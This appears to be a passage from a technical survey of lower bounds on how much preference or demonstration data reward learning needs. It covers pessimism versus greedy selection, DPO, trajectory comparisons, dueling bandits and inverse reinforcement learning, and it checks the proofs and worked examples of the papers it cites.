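The greedy policy has a similar guarantee if the data cover every policy the learner might output. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves both guarantees with the same error term. The greedy bound contains a coverage coefficient for the worst-covered policy the learner might choose, whereas the pessimistic bound contains only the coefficient for the best policy. In the paper's examples, the first coefficient can be arbitrarily larger than the second.

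Pessimism is harder to implement than greedy selection. The learner has to know how large the error might be, and Lee and colleagues' version also requires knowing how likely each response was when the data were collected. With a neural network, minimising over parameters may be intractable. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving a language model away from its original version serves a similar purpose to pessimism, because it keeps the model near responses that the data cover.

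### A limit on every algorithm

Theorem 3.10 in the same paper shows that no algorithm can improve on the rate Λ√(d/n) in the worst case. The construction has S = d/3 equally likely states, numbered from 0, with three actions each. In state s, a₁ has the feature vector e₃ₛ₊₁, a₂ has e₃ₛ₊₂, and a₃ has the zero vector, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each state then has its own block of three entries in θ, and the prover sets each block to one of

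v₋ = (1/d, 1/d + Δ, −2/d − Δ) or
v₊ = (1/d + 2Δ, 1/d + Δ, −2/d − 3Δ).

Both blocks sum to zero because the third entry is a slack coordinate, which no action uses. Action a₁ is better than a₂ by Δ under v₊ and worse by Δ under v₋, and a₃ is never best. With one sign per state, the family has 2^S members.

In each state, a fraction 2/Λ² of the judge's comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, and the rest are between a₂ and a₃. The reward of a₂ is the same under both signs, so the learner can find the sign only from the few comparisons that involve a₁.

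We need to check that these problems have the stated coverage. The data covariance is diagonal, with the entry 2/(SΛ²) for a₁ in each state. If a₁ is the best action everywhere, z has S entries of 1/S, so

zᵀΣ⁻¹z = S · (1/S²) · (SΛ²/2) = Λ²/2.

When Λ ≥ 2, a state in which a₂ is best contributes no more than this, so every member of the family has a coverage coefficient of at most Λ.

The rate now follows from Assouad's lemma. Flipping the sign in one state changes the reward of a₁ by 2Δ, so each relevant comparison has a KL divergence of at most (2Δ)²/8 = Δ²/2. There are 2n/(SΛ²) such comparisons in that state, which makes the total divergence at most

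nΔ²/(SΛ²).

Whichever action the learner takes, its losses under the two signs add up to at least Δ. Its expected loss in that state, averaged over the signs, is therefore at least ½Δ(1 − TV). All the states are alike, so this is also a bound on the average loss over states. Setting Δ = Λ√(S/(2n)) makes the divergence at most ½ and, by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance at most ½. The loss is then at least

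Δ/4 ≈ 0.10·Λ√(d/n).

Zhu and colleagues use Bretagnolle–Huber and a slightly larger Δ, which gives about half this constant.

With d = 30, Λ = 10 and n = 200,000, there are ten states with 20,000 comparisons each, of which only 400 involve a₁. Then Δ is 0.05, and every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 0.0125 on some member of the family. If coverage worsens from Λ = 10 to Λ = 100, keeping the same bound takes 100 times as many comparisons.

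### Two conditions in the theorem

The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times dΛ², but the printed proof requires a larger n. The proof assumes Δ < 1/(6d) to keep the length of θ below 1. With the paper's choice of Δ = Λ√(S/n), n must exceed 12d³Λ², or about 32 million comparisons when d = 30 and Λ = 10. This assumption is stricter than necessary, because the length limit only requires n of order d²Λ², and the example with 200,000 comparisons satisfies that limit. If the class limited the size of each reward instead of the length of θ, the stated dΛ² would be enough. Which limit applies therefore matters when citing the theorem for a high-dimensional problem with a moderate sample.

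The theorem also assumes that Σ is invertible, but in the construction Σ has a zero row for every slack coordinate. The slack coordinates affect neither the answers nor the value of any policy, so we can delete them and drop the sum-to-zero constraint they were there to satisfy. This leaves the same decision problem with 2d/3 coordinates and an invertible Σ.

We can also satisfy the assumption literally by giving each state a fourth action with feature vector e₃ₛ₊₃ and having the judge compare it with a₃ in half of the comparisons that previously went to a₁. The fourth action's reward is always negative, so it is never the best action. Its reward depends on the sign, so the new comparisons help the learner, but only as much as the a₁ comparisons they replace. The bound on the divergence stays at nΔ²/(SΛ²), the coverage coefficient is still at most Λ, and Σ is now invertible. The lower bound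 on the loss does not change.

### One algorithm or all of them

Theorem 3.9 is about a single algorithm, the greedy policy on the maximum likelihood reward. In that example its loss does not vanish as n grows, but pessimism solves the same problem, and so does a rule that ignores the data and always picks a₄. Theorem 3.10 applies to every algorithm, but its lower bound on the loss shrinks as 1/√n, and the hard rewards change with n.

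The case for pessimism over maximum likelihood comes from the example in Theorem 3.9 together with the upper bound for pessimistic learners. Theorem 3.10 does not show that maximum likelihood is worse than other methods, because its bound applies to pessimistic learners too. Neither theorem implies that every method of learning from comparisons keeps losing a fixed amount as the data grow, since Theorem 3.9 does not cover every method and Theorem 3.10 does not establish a permanent loss.

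### When no reward in the class is right

Both theorems assume that some θ gives the true reward exactly. Lee and colleagues drop this assumption and prove a lower bound on the loss that stays positive even with a great deal of data. Their learner sees numerical ratings of individual responses instead of comparisons, and it chooses a policy using a class of 2^d candidate reward functions. The best candidate has a root-mean-square error of μ on the data distribution.

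There are two actions. The policy that generated the data takes a₁ most of the time and a₂ with probability 1/C, where C ≥ 2 is the coverage coefficient in its probability form. Ratings lie between 0 and R, and a₁ has an average rating of R/2 everywhere. The prompts come in two sets, each with half of the total probability:

- On d prompts, the average rating of a₂ is (R/2)(1 ± Δ), with an unknown sign for each prompt. The candidate rewards include every combination of signs, so the learner's only difficulty here is statistical.
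- On m other prompts, the average rating of a₂ is (R/2)(1 ± Δ₀), again with unknown signs. Every candidate wrongly rates the two actions as equal, so these prompts produce the misspecification.

A wrong sign causes a different loss in each set, so Lee and colleagues use a weighted version of Assouad's lemma. It multiplies the loss from each wrong sign by the probability of getting that sign wrong, then sums over all d + m signs.

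On the first set, choosing Δ = ⅓√(Cd/N) makes the signs hard to learn from N ratings. On the second set, μ determines the gap. The candidates' errors are confined to a₂ on those prompts, which make up only 1/(2C) of the data, so an overall root-mean-square error of μ allows an error of μ√(2C) in each of those ratings. This gap doesn't shrink as N grows, so a learner could eventually find the signs if the number of prompts, m, stayed fixed. The proof prevents this by increasing m in proportion to Nμ²/R², which leaves too few ratings of a₂ per prompt to learn the signs.

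For every learner, the expected loss on some member of the family is then at least

(1/48)·(μ√C + R√(Cd/N)).

The theorem requires N ≥ Cd and μ² ≤ R²/(32C). The loss also exceeds half this amount with probability at least 1/8, because the total loss in the construction is never more than a few times its mean. Since C corresponds to Λ², the statistical term has the same form as the bound by Zhu and colleagues.

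With R = 1, C = 8, d = 20, μ = 0.03 and N = 100,000, the sharper constants inside the proof give a loss of at least 0.015 from misspecification and 0.0008 from sampling. The second set has 3,870 prompts, with an average of 1.6 ratings of a₂ each. More data would reduce the sampling term. The misspecification term would stay the same as long as the number of prompts keeps growing, which is a reasonable assumption for a language model because its users keep writing new ones. If the list of prompts were fixed, a learner could ignore the candidates and average the ratings for each prompt.

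The factor √C comes from measuring misspecification as an average over the data. If developers can bound the candidates' error on every response, including rare ones, the misspecification term in this construction is of the same order as that bound, with no coverage factor.

The construction also works for Bradley–Terry comparisons. A pair drawn from the same policy contains both actions with probability at most 2/C. The divergence of such a comparison is at most an eighth of the squared change in the reward difference. The same steps then give a loss of order μ√C + √(Cd/n) for n comparisons.

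### When differences help

Lee and colleagues also ask whether to fit numerical ratings directly or to fit the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Fitting differences helps when some prompts get higher ratings regardless of the response.

In their example, a₁ is better than a₂ by 0.125 on two equally common prompts, but one prompt adds 0.75 to every rating. In the data, a₁ makes up a quarter of the responses to that prompt and three quarters of the responses to the other, so its average rating is 0.31, against 0.56 for a₂. The learner chooses between two candidate rewards. The first gives the true action scores without the prompt effect, and the second gives each action its average rating. With a probability that approaches 1 as the number of sampled prompts grows, the second fits the ratings better, so the greedy policy picks a₂ and loses 0.125. The 0.75 cancels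 in the difference between two ratings from the same prompt, so a learner that fits these differences chooses the first candidate if at least one sampled prompt has ratings of both actions.

Like the failure in Theorem 3.9, this is a failure of one method on one class of rewards. A class that allowed each prompt its own baseline would avoid it. Bradley–Terry comparisons cancel prompt effects, as differences do. Neither can cancel the misspecification in the lower bound, because there the candidates are wrong about which response is better.

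For linear rewards, neither fitting the ratings nor fitting their differences is always best. Differences contain little information about a feature that rarely varies between responses to the same prompt, whereas the ratings may still reveal its weight. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight ratings each, fitting the ratings gave a lower loss when there was no prompt effect, as long as the data covered every action. Fitting differences became better as the prompt effect grew.

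Lee and colleagues then tested both methods on responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using the scores of three existing reward models as ratings. They trained on 800 prompts and tested on 200 others. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, fitting differences gave a significantly lower loss for all three reward models, and with 512 it reduced the loss by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few developers could afford that many human ratings per prompt, so the result is most relevant when a model supplies the ratings.

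### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. A lower bound that holds for every learner using the same comparisons also applies to DPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves such a bound for pairs of responses drawn from a fixed base model.

The hard instances have one prompt and d + 1 responses with one-hot features. The base model gives one common response with probability 1 − q and each of the d others with probability q/d. The rewards are such that the target policy is nearly uniform, so the common response must be much worse than the rare ones. The rare responses differ from one another only by small amounts ±τ, with equally many pluses and minuses. A packing of these sign vectors and Fano's inequality show that the KL divergence between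 the target policy and the learned one is at least of order

C/n, up to a ceiling of order 1/d²,

where C is of order d/q. The paper also bounds the sum of the absolute errors in θ from below by a constant times d√(C/n), again up to a ceiling. Both results measure the distance to a target policy, so neither is directly a bound on lost reward.

The proof also overestimates how informative the data are. Suppose q is 1% and d is 100. About 2% of pairs contain a rare response, and the proof treats all of them as informative. But nearly all of them compare a rare response with the common one, whose reward is lower by about 9, so the judge picks the rare response almost every time and the small differences ±τ hardly affect the answer. Only one pair in 10,000 contains two rare responses. The lower bound is still valid, but this example actually requires many more comparisons.

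The rate of 1/n is consistent with the 1/√n in Theorem 3.10 because the two results measure different things. The target policy here maximises the reward minus a penalty of κ times the KL divergence from the base model. A policy's loss in this penalised objective equals κ times its KL divergence from the target policy, and that divergence is roughly quadratic in the reward error.

Suppose the base model gives two responses equally often. An error of e in their reward difference then causes a penalised loss of at most e²/(8κ). With κ = 0.1 and similar rewards, the average penalised loss is at most about 0.005 after 1,000 comparisons, and 100,000 comparisons reduce this bound to about 0.00005. For a learner that picks the response with more votes, the worst-case loss in reward falls only from 0.011 to 0.0011 over the same range.

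*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) compares the two rates for learning from a fixed data set. With the penalty and good coverage of the best policy, about 1/ε samples are enough for a loss of ε. The classical lower bound without the penalty is of order 1/ε². The faster rate depends on κ, and as κ approaches zero, the quadratic bound becomes useless and the slower rate applies again.

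Sharp lower bounds for the penalised problem can also need new proof methods. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) finds that applying Le Cam's, Assouad's or Fano's method directly does not give sharp enough bounds when several actions are optimal. The paper nearly settles the sample complexity for problems where each action has its own separate reward.

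All these limits assume a fixed data set. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also analyses DPO when the model generates new pairs after each update. For rewards of bounded size, learning θ to accuracy ε from the base model's responses takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons. The paper's main bound for the updated model is C·log(1/ε), but its proof also needs batches of order 1/ε², ignoring other factors. New responses therefore replace the product of C and 1/ε² with roughly the larger of the two. Wei, Guo and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, likewise remove the dependence on offline coverage from their upper bounds by letting the learner explore and collect new comparisons. Their policy must also keep an expected cost below a limit.

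## Comparing whole trajectories, and choosing the comparisons

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish, such as everything a robot does to clear a table or a language model does to write a long proof. A judge who rates or compares trajectories gives evidence about the sum of the rewards along the way, but not directly about any single step. How many extra judgements the learner needs as a result depends on the noise in the judgements and on which trajectories the judge sees. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid some of these extra judgements.

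### One label for H steps

Ren and Xie prove their lower bound for trajectory labels on a problem where the labels are the only source of difficulty. Each of the H steps has one state and two actions, and both actions lead to the next step. At every step, one action has a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other has (1 − Δ)/2. A binary vector of length H records which action is better at each step. The policy that collects the data picks each action uniformly at random.

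After each trajectory, the learner sees one label. If the total reward is R, the label is H with probability R/H and 0 otherwise, so its average is R. For a trajectory with k worse actions, the probability of the label H is

½ + Δ/2 − kΔ/H.

Take two members of this family whose vectors differ in m places. On a random trajectory, their values of k differ by a sum of m independent terms, each +1 or −1, so the squared difference averages m. For Δ up to ½, the KL divergence of a label is at most eight times the squared difference in probability. The divergence after n trajectories is therefore at most

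8nΔ²m/H² ≤ 8nΔ²/H.

The Gilbert–Varshamov bound supplies at least e^(H/8) vectors, any two of which differ in at least H/8 places. Ren and Xie set Δ = H/(16√n), which makes the divergence at most H/32, a quarter of the guaranteed log M. By Fano's inequality, every learner then picks the wrong vector at least half the time, provided H is at least 23. A policy that favours the worse action at some step loses at least Δ/2 there, so the expected loss is at least

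H²/(1024√n).

Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, and Ren and Xie's algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes n ≥ 64H², which keeps the bound at or below H/8192. The proof only needs Δ ≤ ½, which holds once n ≥ H²/64, so the result extends to losses of up to H/128.

### How much of the cost is noise

Assouad's lemma gives a larger constant on the same family. Changing the better action at one step changes the probability of the label H by Δ/H, so the divergence per label is about 2Δ²/H². The best choice of Δ then gives a loss of about H²/(8√n). The same calculation works for other kinds of label, as the table shows for small Δ.

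| What the learner sees after each trajectory | Lower bound on the loss | Trajectories for a loss of 1 when H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy 0-or-1 rating of every step | H/(8√n) | 156 |
| Only the sum of those ratings | H^1.5/(8√n) | 15,600 |
| One label, either 0 or H | H²/(8√n) | 1,560,000 |

Replacing the step ratings with their sum multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H. The second factor of H comes from the noise, because a label of 0 or H has a standard deviation of about H/2, whereas the sum of the ratings has one of about √H/2. The H⁴ rate therefore applies to records of success or failure, and a more carefully graded total score can be far more informative.

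Ren and Xie compare their lower bound of H⁴/ε² with an earlier one of H³/ε² for data with step labels, and conclude that trajectory labels require a factor of H more data. On their own family of problems the gap is H², because step labels there need only about H²/ε² trajectories. The H³ bound must come from problems that are harder than this chain in some other way.

Suppose the judge prefers one trajectory to another with probability σ(γ × the difference in total reward), where γ measures the judge's consistency. Two random trajectories take different actions at a given step half the time, so changing which action is better at that step produces a divergence of at most γ²Δ²/4 per comparison. By Assouad's lemma, the learner then needs at least H²/(8γ²ε²) comparisons. If γ = 1, the judge notices a one-point difference as easily between long trajectories as between short ones, and the bound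 is 1,250 comparisons in the example. If γ = 1/H, the judge responds to the average reward per step, and the bound is again of order H⁴/ε², or 12.5 million comparisons in the example.

All of this relies on the total reward being a sum. Suppose instead that a trajectory earns 1 if every action is right and 0 otherwise. A random trajectory then succeeds with probability 2^(−H), so almost every label is 0 whichever vector is true. Ren and Xie prove that in the worst case any learner still has an expected loss of at least 1/8 after 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 trajectories for 20 steps.

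### Covering the steps but not the trajectories

Coverage also becomes more complicated with several steps. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) define two coefficients that extend the probability ratio used to measure coverage for single responses. The per-step coefficient is the largest ratio over all steps, states and actions, and the per-trajectory coefficient is the largest over whole trajectories. They show that the first can be C while the second is C^H, where H is the number of steps. With C = 2 and 20 steps, the second is about a million.

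A bounded per-step coefficient is enough for efficient learning when the learner sees every step's reward, but Zhan and colleagues prove that this does not hold for comparisons of trajectories. For any C above 1 and at least two steps, there are problems with a per-step coefficient of at most C on which every learner loses at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1), however many comparisons it sees.

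A two-step example shows how comparing whole trajectories can fail even when the data include both actions at every step. Half of the trajectories in the data take action 0 and then action 1, and the other half take 1 and then 0. One candidate reward gives a point for each 1 and nothing for each 0, and the other does the reverse. Every trajectory in the data earns exactly one point under both candidates, so the judge is indifferent between the trajectories, and even exact totals would not distinguish the candidates. But the best trajectory is 1, 1 under the first reward and 0, 0 under the second, and any policy loses at least one point under one of them. The per-step coefficient is only 2, but the per-trajectory coefficient is infinite because neither of the best trajectories appears in the data. Rating each step in a single trajectory would show which candidate is correct.

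*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the work of Zhan and colleagues as showing that trajectory coverage is essential for learning from a fixed set of preferences. That is too strong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that per-step coverage suffices when a single policy collects the data, choosing each action from the current state alone. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in any policy's value is at most of order

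H^1.5·√(C·log(|R|/δ)/n),

where C is that policy's per-step coefficient and |R| is the number of candidate rewards. They extend the result to Bradley–Terry comparisons. Ren and Xie's chain is an example, since its per-trajectory coefficient is 2^H but the number of trajectories needed is only of order H⁴/ε².

In the two-step example, the second action depends on the first, which the state does not record, so no single policy of this kind could have produced the data. On the chain, the coin tosses are independent, so errors at different steps cannot cancel in every trajectory. A reward that fits the trajectory totals on the chain must therefore be nearly right at every step, apart from constants that shift reward between steps without affecting any decision.

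This guarantee does not extend to logs pooled from several systems, for which per-step coverage is not sufficient. For example, a mixture of data from one policy that always takes 0, 1 and another that always takes 1, 0 reproduces the failure exactly. The guarantee also adds little when a language model's state is the whole text so far, because the last state and action then determine the entire trajectory, which makes the two coefficients equal. Jia and colleagues describe their improvement for DPO as potentially exponential, but it can be large only when different trajectories pass through the same states.

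### Counting answers

So far the data have been fixed, but the learner can also choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. The simplest lower bound for this setting comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. After k yes-or-no questions there are at most 2^k sequences, and the learner makes one guess for each. If the true reward is equally likely to be any of M candidates, the guess is right with probability at most 2^k/M. Identifying the reward with certainty therefore takes at least log₂M questions, however the learner chooses them.

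Suppose the reward has d unknown weights between −1 and 1, and the learner must find each one to within ε. A grid of rewards spaced slightly more than 2ε apart has about (1/ε)^d members, so the learner needs at least

d·log₂(1/ε)

questions. For ten weights and ε = 0.01, that is 67.

If the judge makes no mistakes, binary search almost achieves this. The learner must already know the weight of one feature, such as money. It asks whether the judge would rather have one more unit of feature j or t units of money, and learns from the answer whether θ_j is above t. Each question halves the interval that contains θ_j, so seven questions per weight are enough, or 70 for all the weights. Without a feature of known weight, the learner could never determine the overall scale of θ from a perfect judge's answers, because doubling every weight leaves every answer the same.

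Bradley–Terry noise makes the task much harder. Consider the 2^d rewards whose weights are all +ε or −ε, and suppose that the differences x in the unknown features have length at most 1. Changing the sign of θ_j changes the reward difference by 2ε|x_j|, so the divergence of one answer is at most

(2εx_j)²/8 = ε²x_j²/2.

The squares x_j² add up to at most 1, so each answer provides a total divergence of at most ε²/2 for all d signs. The data-processing argument used earlier for two hypotheses requires a divergence of at least 2.65 to get one sign right 95% of the time. The learner therefore needs at least

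n = 5.3·d/ε²

comparisons. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01 this is 530,000, against 70 for a perfect judge. The chain rule for KL divergence extends the bound to learners that choose each question adaptively.

The 1/ε² dependence arises because answers become noisier as the options get closer in value, not from noise alone. If a judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however close the options are, the learner can ask each of the 70 questions 11 times and take the majority answer. This finds every weight with a probability of about 98%. It takes 770 answers, and that number still grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε). Under the Bradley–Terry model, binary search soon reaches questions on which the judge is almost indifferent, so the answers become nearly random. The number of questions an adaptive learner saves therefore depends on how people choose between close options, and the model's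 assumption about this needs its own evidence.

### When the compared items have a cost

Sometimes the comparisons themselves matter, as when a website shows two items to a real user and records which one the user picks. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two items in each of T rounds, sees which one wins, and tries to keep its regret small, where regret is the total value lost compared with choosing the best item every time.

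Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, measure an item's value by its Borda score, the probability that it beats an item drawn at random. This score makes sense even when preferences are cyclic, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Both items shown in a round count towards the regret.

Their hard family has a parameter θ in {−Δ, +Δ}^d and 2^(d+1) items. Half of the items are good, and each good item has its own vector b of d signs. The other half are bad. The probabilities are as follows:

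- Two good items tie, each winning with probability ½, and so do two bad items.
- A good item beats a bad one with probability ¾ + ⟨b,θ⟩.

A good item's Borda score is therefore 5/8 + ½⟨b,θ⟩, and a bad item's is 3/8. The best item is the good item whose signs match those of θ. Comparisons between good items are always fair coin tosses, so they contain no information about θ. To learn anything about θ, the learner has to include a bad item in the comparison, which adds at least ¼ to its regret each time.

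The proof plays two lower bounds on the regret against each other. Let X be the expected number of comparisons between a good and a bad item, averaged over the family. The regret is at least X/4, because each of these comparisons includes a bad item. If X is small, the learner can't find the signs, and a Bretagnolle–Huber argument for each coordinate shows that the regret is at least a constant times

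ΔdT·exp(−40Δ²X).

Setting Δ = (dT)^(−1/3)/√40 makes the larger of the two bounds at least of order d^(2/3)T^(2/3), whatever X is. (The printed proof omits a factor of ½ when it converts wrong signs into Borda scores, which affects only the constant.)

The rate also follows from a rough calculation. After m informative comparisons, the learner can still get the signs of θ's coordinates wrong if they are about 1/√m in size, which adds up to about d/√m regret in each later round. The total regret is of order m + dT/√m, which is smallest when m is of order (dT)^(2/3), and the regret is then of the same order. In an ordinary linear bandit, the learner picks one item per round and sees a noisy reward. Even nearly optimal items provide information about θ, so the learner can avoid bad items and still learn in every round. In effect m = T, and the regret is of order d√T. With d = 10 and a million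 rounds, and ignoring constants, the Borda regret is 46,000 and the linear bandit's is 10,000.

This result depends on counting the regret from both items. If only the first item counted, the learner could compare each candidate with a random opponent, which would add no regret, and treat the outcome as a reward. This gives a regret of order √T. Wu and colleagues tested a standard algorithm of this kind on their hard family, and its regret grew in proportion to T because the random opponent added regret in every round.

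The paper's algorithm first explores with a planned set of comparisons, then compares the item with the highest estimated Borda score against itself for the remaining rounds. Its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when the slope of the link function stays above a fixed constant. If there are only K items, a different setting of the algorithm reduces the regret to order (d·log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is smaller unless K is exponentially large in d.

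The lower bound does not apply to the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. In the hard family, two good items tie against each other but have different chances of beating the same bad item, which no set of item scores could produce. When each item has its own features and a Bradley–Terry reward, Wu and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm by Saha achieves a reward regret of about d√T. The Borda regret is at most a quarter of the reward regret. The T^(2/3) rate therefore comes from allowing preferences that no reward function explains. It also does not matter to a developer who pays annotators the same amount to compare bad responses as good ones.

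### Large reward differences

Many upper bounds for learning from preferences contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The cause is the slope of the logistic function, σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which falls from ¼ at u = 0 to about e^(−|u|) for large differences. The same slope causes ζ to grow with the limit B on item scores.

Some fixed data sets make an exponential factor unavoidable. Suppose the judge compares A only with C, and A is better than C by either 9.9 or 10.1. The learner already knows that B is better than C by 10, and wants to know whether A is better than B. By the data-processing argument, any learner needs about three million comparisons to be right 95% of the time in both cases. If the judge compared A directly with B, the same argument would give a lower bound of 531. The ratio is about 5,500, or e^10/4.

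Zhan and colleagues' upper bound for comparisons of trajectories contains the factor e^(2r), where r is the largest possible total reward. In the example with A, B and C, a factor of e^r is enough for large samples. For r = 10, e^r is about 22,000 and e^(2r) is about 490 million. The extra e^r appears when a proof bounds the error in a preference probability by about 1/√n and then divides by the slope. That error bound is loose for probabilities close to 0 or 1, which can be estimated much more accurately.

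Ren and Xie's guarantee for comparisons has a similar factor. They describe it as preserving the H² dependence of their result for trajectory labels "up to preference model constants", but those constants depend on H. One of them multiplies the loss by √(1 + 1/α), where

α = (γ²/2)·σ′(γH).

For fixed γ, 1/α grows roughly as e^(γH). Even with the most favourable γ for each H, about 2.4/H, α is only 0.22/H². The guarantee on the loss is then of order H³/√n at best, so it requires on the order of H⁶/ε² comparisons to bring the loss down to ε.

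These guarantees use the largest difference that could occur, but a typical data set also contains pairs with similar total rewards. In Ren and Xie's chain with 100 steps, Δ = 1 and γ = 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 100, but for random trajectories the difference has a standard deviation of only about 7. The slope averages 0.055 over such pairs, which is more than a fifth of its maximum. The exponential penalty therefore applies to a fixed data set when the judge compares the relevant options only with much better or much worse ones, and random trajectories often avoid this.

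A learner that chooses its comparisons can select pairs of options with similar rewards. Suppose it must estimate the difference in reward between two options that are R points apart, and it has intermediate options spaced one point apart. Dividing n comparisons equally among the R neighbouring pairs gives an estimate with a variance of about 5R²/n, whereas comparing the two original options directly gives about e^R/n. For R = 20, these variances are about 2,000/n and 490 million/n.

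A language model does not start with such a ladder of responses, but it can build one as it improves. *Avoiding exp(Rmax) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that collects new comparisons during training, and proves that the number it needs grows polynomially with the reward range. The algorithm repeatedly updates the policy that supplies the opposing responses. A good response and an excellent one both beat a weak opponent almost every time, so comparing each with a stronger opponent makes the difference between them easier to detect.

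Asking about single actions is another way to reduce the range. Zhan and colleagues analyse a judge who compares two actions in the same state by the total reward that would follow if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The range is then the most reward that one wrong action can lose, which may be much smaller than the difference between two whole trajectories. In a 100-step task where the agent can recover from any mistake after losing two points, the range falls from as much as 100 to 2. However, the judge has to foresee the consequences of each action, which is harder than comparing two finished results.

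## Demonstrations by an optimal expert: finding one reward that explains them

Demonstrations by an optimal expert show which action is best, though not by how much, and the learner needs few of them. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that seeing a perfectly rational expert act once in each state is enough to determine the optimal policy, so 100 observed choices are enough for 100 states.

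The learner must then find a reward that explains the policy. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved a lower bound for this task, the first for inverse reinforcement learning, in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### The inequalities of Ng and Russell

Suppose there are n states and the reward depends only on the state, so it is a vector R with n entries. The process never stops, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. We label the actions so that the expert takes a₁ in every state. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row s contains the probabilities of the next state after taking a in state s, and let P₁ be the matrix for the expert's action a₁.

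The expert's value in each state is the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows:

V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

An agent that takes action a once and then copies the expert gets R + γP_aV. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no such single deviation helps in any state. R and γ are the same on both sides, so the condition reduces to P₁V ≥ P_aV, the step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives from Bellman's optimality equation. Substituting for V gives

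(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

This is the theorem of Ng and Russell, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* states in the same form. With k actions there are n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each state and alternative action. Each has the form ⟨F,R⟩ ≥ 0, where the vector F depends only on the transition probabilities and γ, so it restricts R to one side of a plane through the origin. Positive multiples and sums of solutions are also solutions, so the solutions form a cone.

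Every cone contains the constant rewards, because each row of P₁ − P_a sums to zero. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it explains the expert's behaviour but gives no information about the task. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell avoid constant rewards by choosing the reward that best separates the expert's action from the next best action. They also penalise large rewards, and solve the problem as a linear programme.

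### When some reward makes the expert strictly right

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) divides these problems into three kinds by the shape of the cone.

Suppose there are two states, and the expert stays put in both although switching is possible. Staying in state 1 is optimal only if R₁ ≥ R₂, and staying in state 2 only if R₂ ≥ R₁. Only constant rewards explain this expert. (The paper describes this kind of problem as having no nonzero solution, which overlooks the constants.)

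If we add a third state, where the expert also stays although it could move to state 1, the reward (0, 0, 1) explains the behaviour and isn't constant. But the expert is still indifferent in the first two states, and no reward makes its action strictly better in every state. In problems like this, a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can leave no useful solution, so no finite sample is sure to be enough.

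In the remaining kind, at least one reward satisfies every inequality strictly. Komanduru and Honorio measure how comfortably. A problem is β-strictly separable if some reward with |R₁| + … + |R_n| = 1 satisfies

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ β > 0

in every state and for every other action. Multiplied by γ, the left-hand side is the value that an agent would lose by taking the wrong action once. The limit on the size of R is necessary because doubling the reward would otherwise double the margin.

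The margin matters because state rewards can be very sensitive to the dynamics. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which the expert's action leads to one of two states with nearly equal probability. An arbitrarily small change that moves the first state's probability from above one half to below it reverses which state must have the higher reward.

### Building the hard instances

The 2021 lower bound uses problems with two actions. The expert's action a₁ is the same in all of them: from any state, it leads to each of the n states with probability 1/n. This choice simplifies the inequalities. P₁R is then a constant vector, so multiplying R by (I − γP₁)⁻¹ only adds a constant to it, and the rows of P₁ − P₂ cancel that constant. The condition becomes

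(P₁ − P₂)R ≥ 0,

and the discount factor drops out. Everything now depends on the second action's matrix P₂, which varies from one instance to the next.

Each row of P₁ − P₂ must sum to zero, so the proof rotates the rows into n − 1 free coordinates, as in the constructions for item scores.

The vectors come from a spherical code, a set of points on the unit sphere with an angle of at least θ between any two. Joining neighbouring points forms a solid with flat faces, each with n − 1 corners. The paper illustrates this with a regular icosahedron, which has 12 corners and 20 triangular faces and so gives 20 instances with four states each.

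Lines from the origin through a face sweep out a cone, and cones from different faces overlap only at their edges. For each face, the prover does the following:

1. Find the n − 1 planes through the origin that bound the cone.
2. Take the vector perpendicular to each plane, pointing into the cone, and scale it to length ε.
3. Use these vectors, rotated back, as the rows of P₁ − P₂. There is one row too many, so repeat the first vector.
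4. Take the direction through the middle of the face as the reward.

A reward then satisfies the inequalities for that instance exactly when it lies in that cone. A reward strictly inside one cone fails in every other instance, so a learner that finds a strictly valid reward has also identified the instance.

The inequalities must be strict, because with ≥ the learner could output R = 0 for every instance without using any data.

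### Which state is the worst?

A code with many points gives many instances but narrow cones, and therefore a small β. Both corollaries in the paper use the smallest possible code, a simplex with n points and n faces, so the family has only n members.

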